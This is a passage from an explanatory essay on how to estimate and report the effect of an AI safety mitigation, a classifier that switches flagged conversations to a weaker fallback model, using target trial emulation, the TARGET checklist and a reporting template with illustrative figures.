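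According to the same guidelines, existing frameworks deal poorly with versions, since many assume the treatment stays the same throughout. A mitigation often has several versions at once. Suppose that 40% of the triggered conversations in the three-band log got a refusal, 60% got a fallback model, and the two groups were equally risky. Refusals would cut the harm rate from 21.9% to zero, so the fallback must have cut it by 11.9 points for the ATT to be −15.9 points. If more customers set up the fallback, so that only 10% of triggered conversations got a refusal, the ATT would shrink to −12.9 points even though neither version had changed.

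### Describing the trial that the log stands in for

Epidemiologists can make such details explicit with a method called target trial emulation. The researcher first writes the protocol for the randomised trial that would answer the question, then explains how each part of it corresponds to the available data. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a 21-item checklist, known as the TARGET statement. The checklist covers eligibility, the treatments compared, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcomes, and the assumptions the analysis needs.

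For a mitigation, the protocol might make a conversation eligible when the classifier's score first crosses the threshold. At that moment, a random draw would assign the request to either the fallback model or the original model. Follow-up would start immediately and end 24 hours after the user's last message. The outcome would be whether any reply contains harmful detail.

If the trigger is deterministic, the evaluator will have trouble matching this protocol to a log, because every eligible conversation went to the fallback and the second arm of the trial is empty. Cashin and colleagues ask researchers to report how many individuals were eligible and how many were assigned to each treatment, and a zero for the second arm would reveal the problem before anyone looked at an effect estimate. To fill that arm, the evaluator must widen eligibility to include conversations that the trigger did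 not flag, such as all those that a separate grader rates as medium- or high-risk. The trial then has a different population, and the evaluator has to defend the claim that its flagged and unflagged conversations are comparable.

The protocol also requires the evaluator to describe the comparison. Cashin and colleagues ask researchers to describe treatments, including "usual care", in enough detail that someone could carry them out. Describing the comparison as "no mitigation" wouldn't be enough, because the original model already refuses some requests, and a developer may run several other safeguards alongside the one under study.

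Many studies could benefit from this discipline. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a representative sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70% of which had at least one bias that the researchers introduced through the design, such as immortal time bias. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review that compares the two kinds of study, expresses "cautious optimism" about emulations and finds them most useful when they can follow the trial closely, which isn't possible with a log that has no comparable untriggered conversations. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using the TARGET checklist to judge a study's quality or risk of bias. TARGET also covers only studies that adjust for confounders measured at the start, so a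 comparison of conversations on either side of a threshold would need further items.

### A short reporting template

The sociologists Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart make a similar demand in *What Is Your Estimand?*, asking researchers to define their target quantity in terms that exist "outside of any statistical model". "The coefficient on the fired variable" fails this test. "The change in the share of flagged conversations that end in a harmful reply" is much better, but it doesn't specify the trigger, the period or the alternative.

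The eight items below would supply most of the missing information. The entries describe the original three-band log, but the date and version number are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation, followed from the first message on which the mitigation fired or could have fired |
| Period | 1 to 30 September |
| Trigger version | Version 3, with the same threshold throughout |
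| Comparator | The original model answers, with its own refusals and all other safeguards on; when the mitigation fires, a weaker model answers instead |
| Outcome | At least one harmful reply before the conversation ends |
| Population | The 1,790 conversations where the mitigation fired: 800 high-risk, 900 medium-risk and 90 low-risk |
| Firing rate | 1.79% of 100,000 conversations: 80%, 10% and 0.1% by band |
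| Share of triggered cases matched | 100% in every band, but only 200 conversations stand in for the 800 high-risk ones |

The population entry should also list any traffic that the trigger never screened. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. During that time, a figure for "all traffic" would have been wrong unless it excluded those platforms.

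*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests that a well-scoped finding should fit into one sentence with blanks for the population, the treatment, the effect and its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. Adapted to a log, the result might read:

> In September, version 3 of the trigger fired in 1,790 conversations, or 1.79% of traffic. Switching these conversations to the weaker model, instead of letting the original model answer, lowered the share ending in a harmful reply by an estimated 15.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 19.3). The switch therefore prevented about 285 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, assuming it had no effect on conversations where the trigger didn't fire.

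The last item in the table would reveal an error that the sentence alone might hide. If the evaluator had matched without replacement and dropped the unmatched conversations, the estimate would have been −8.8 points, and the share matched would have been 66% overall but 25% in the high band. The template needs the breakdown by band because the overall share might look tolerable on its own.

Suppose the developer had announced only that its safeguard "cuts harmful replies by 73%". That is true of the triggered conversations, but across all traffic harmful replies fall by only 24%. Even a reader who guessed that the figure covers only triggered conversations would not know the baseline rate. For example, OpenAI reports that a 2026 update improved safe-response performance by 52% in cases involving harm to others. That could mean a rise from 50% to 76% or from 10% to 15%. Cashin and colleagues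 ask for both absolute and relative effects where both apply.

The vague claim would also mislead readers about the threshold change. After the change, the reduction among triggered conversations falls from 73% to 68%, while the reduction over all traffic rises from 24% to 38%. A developer that advertised the figure for triggered conversations would seem to have made its product less safe.
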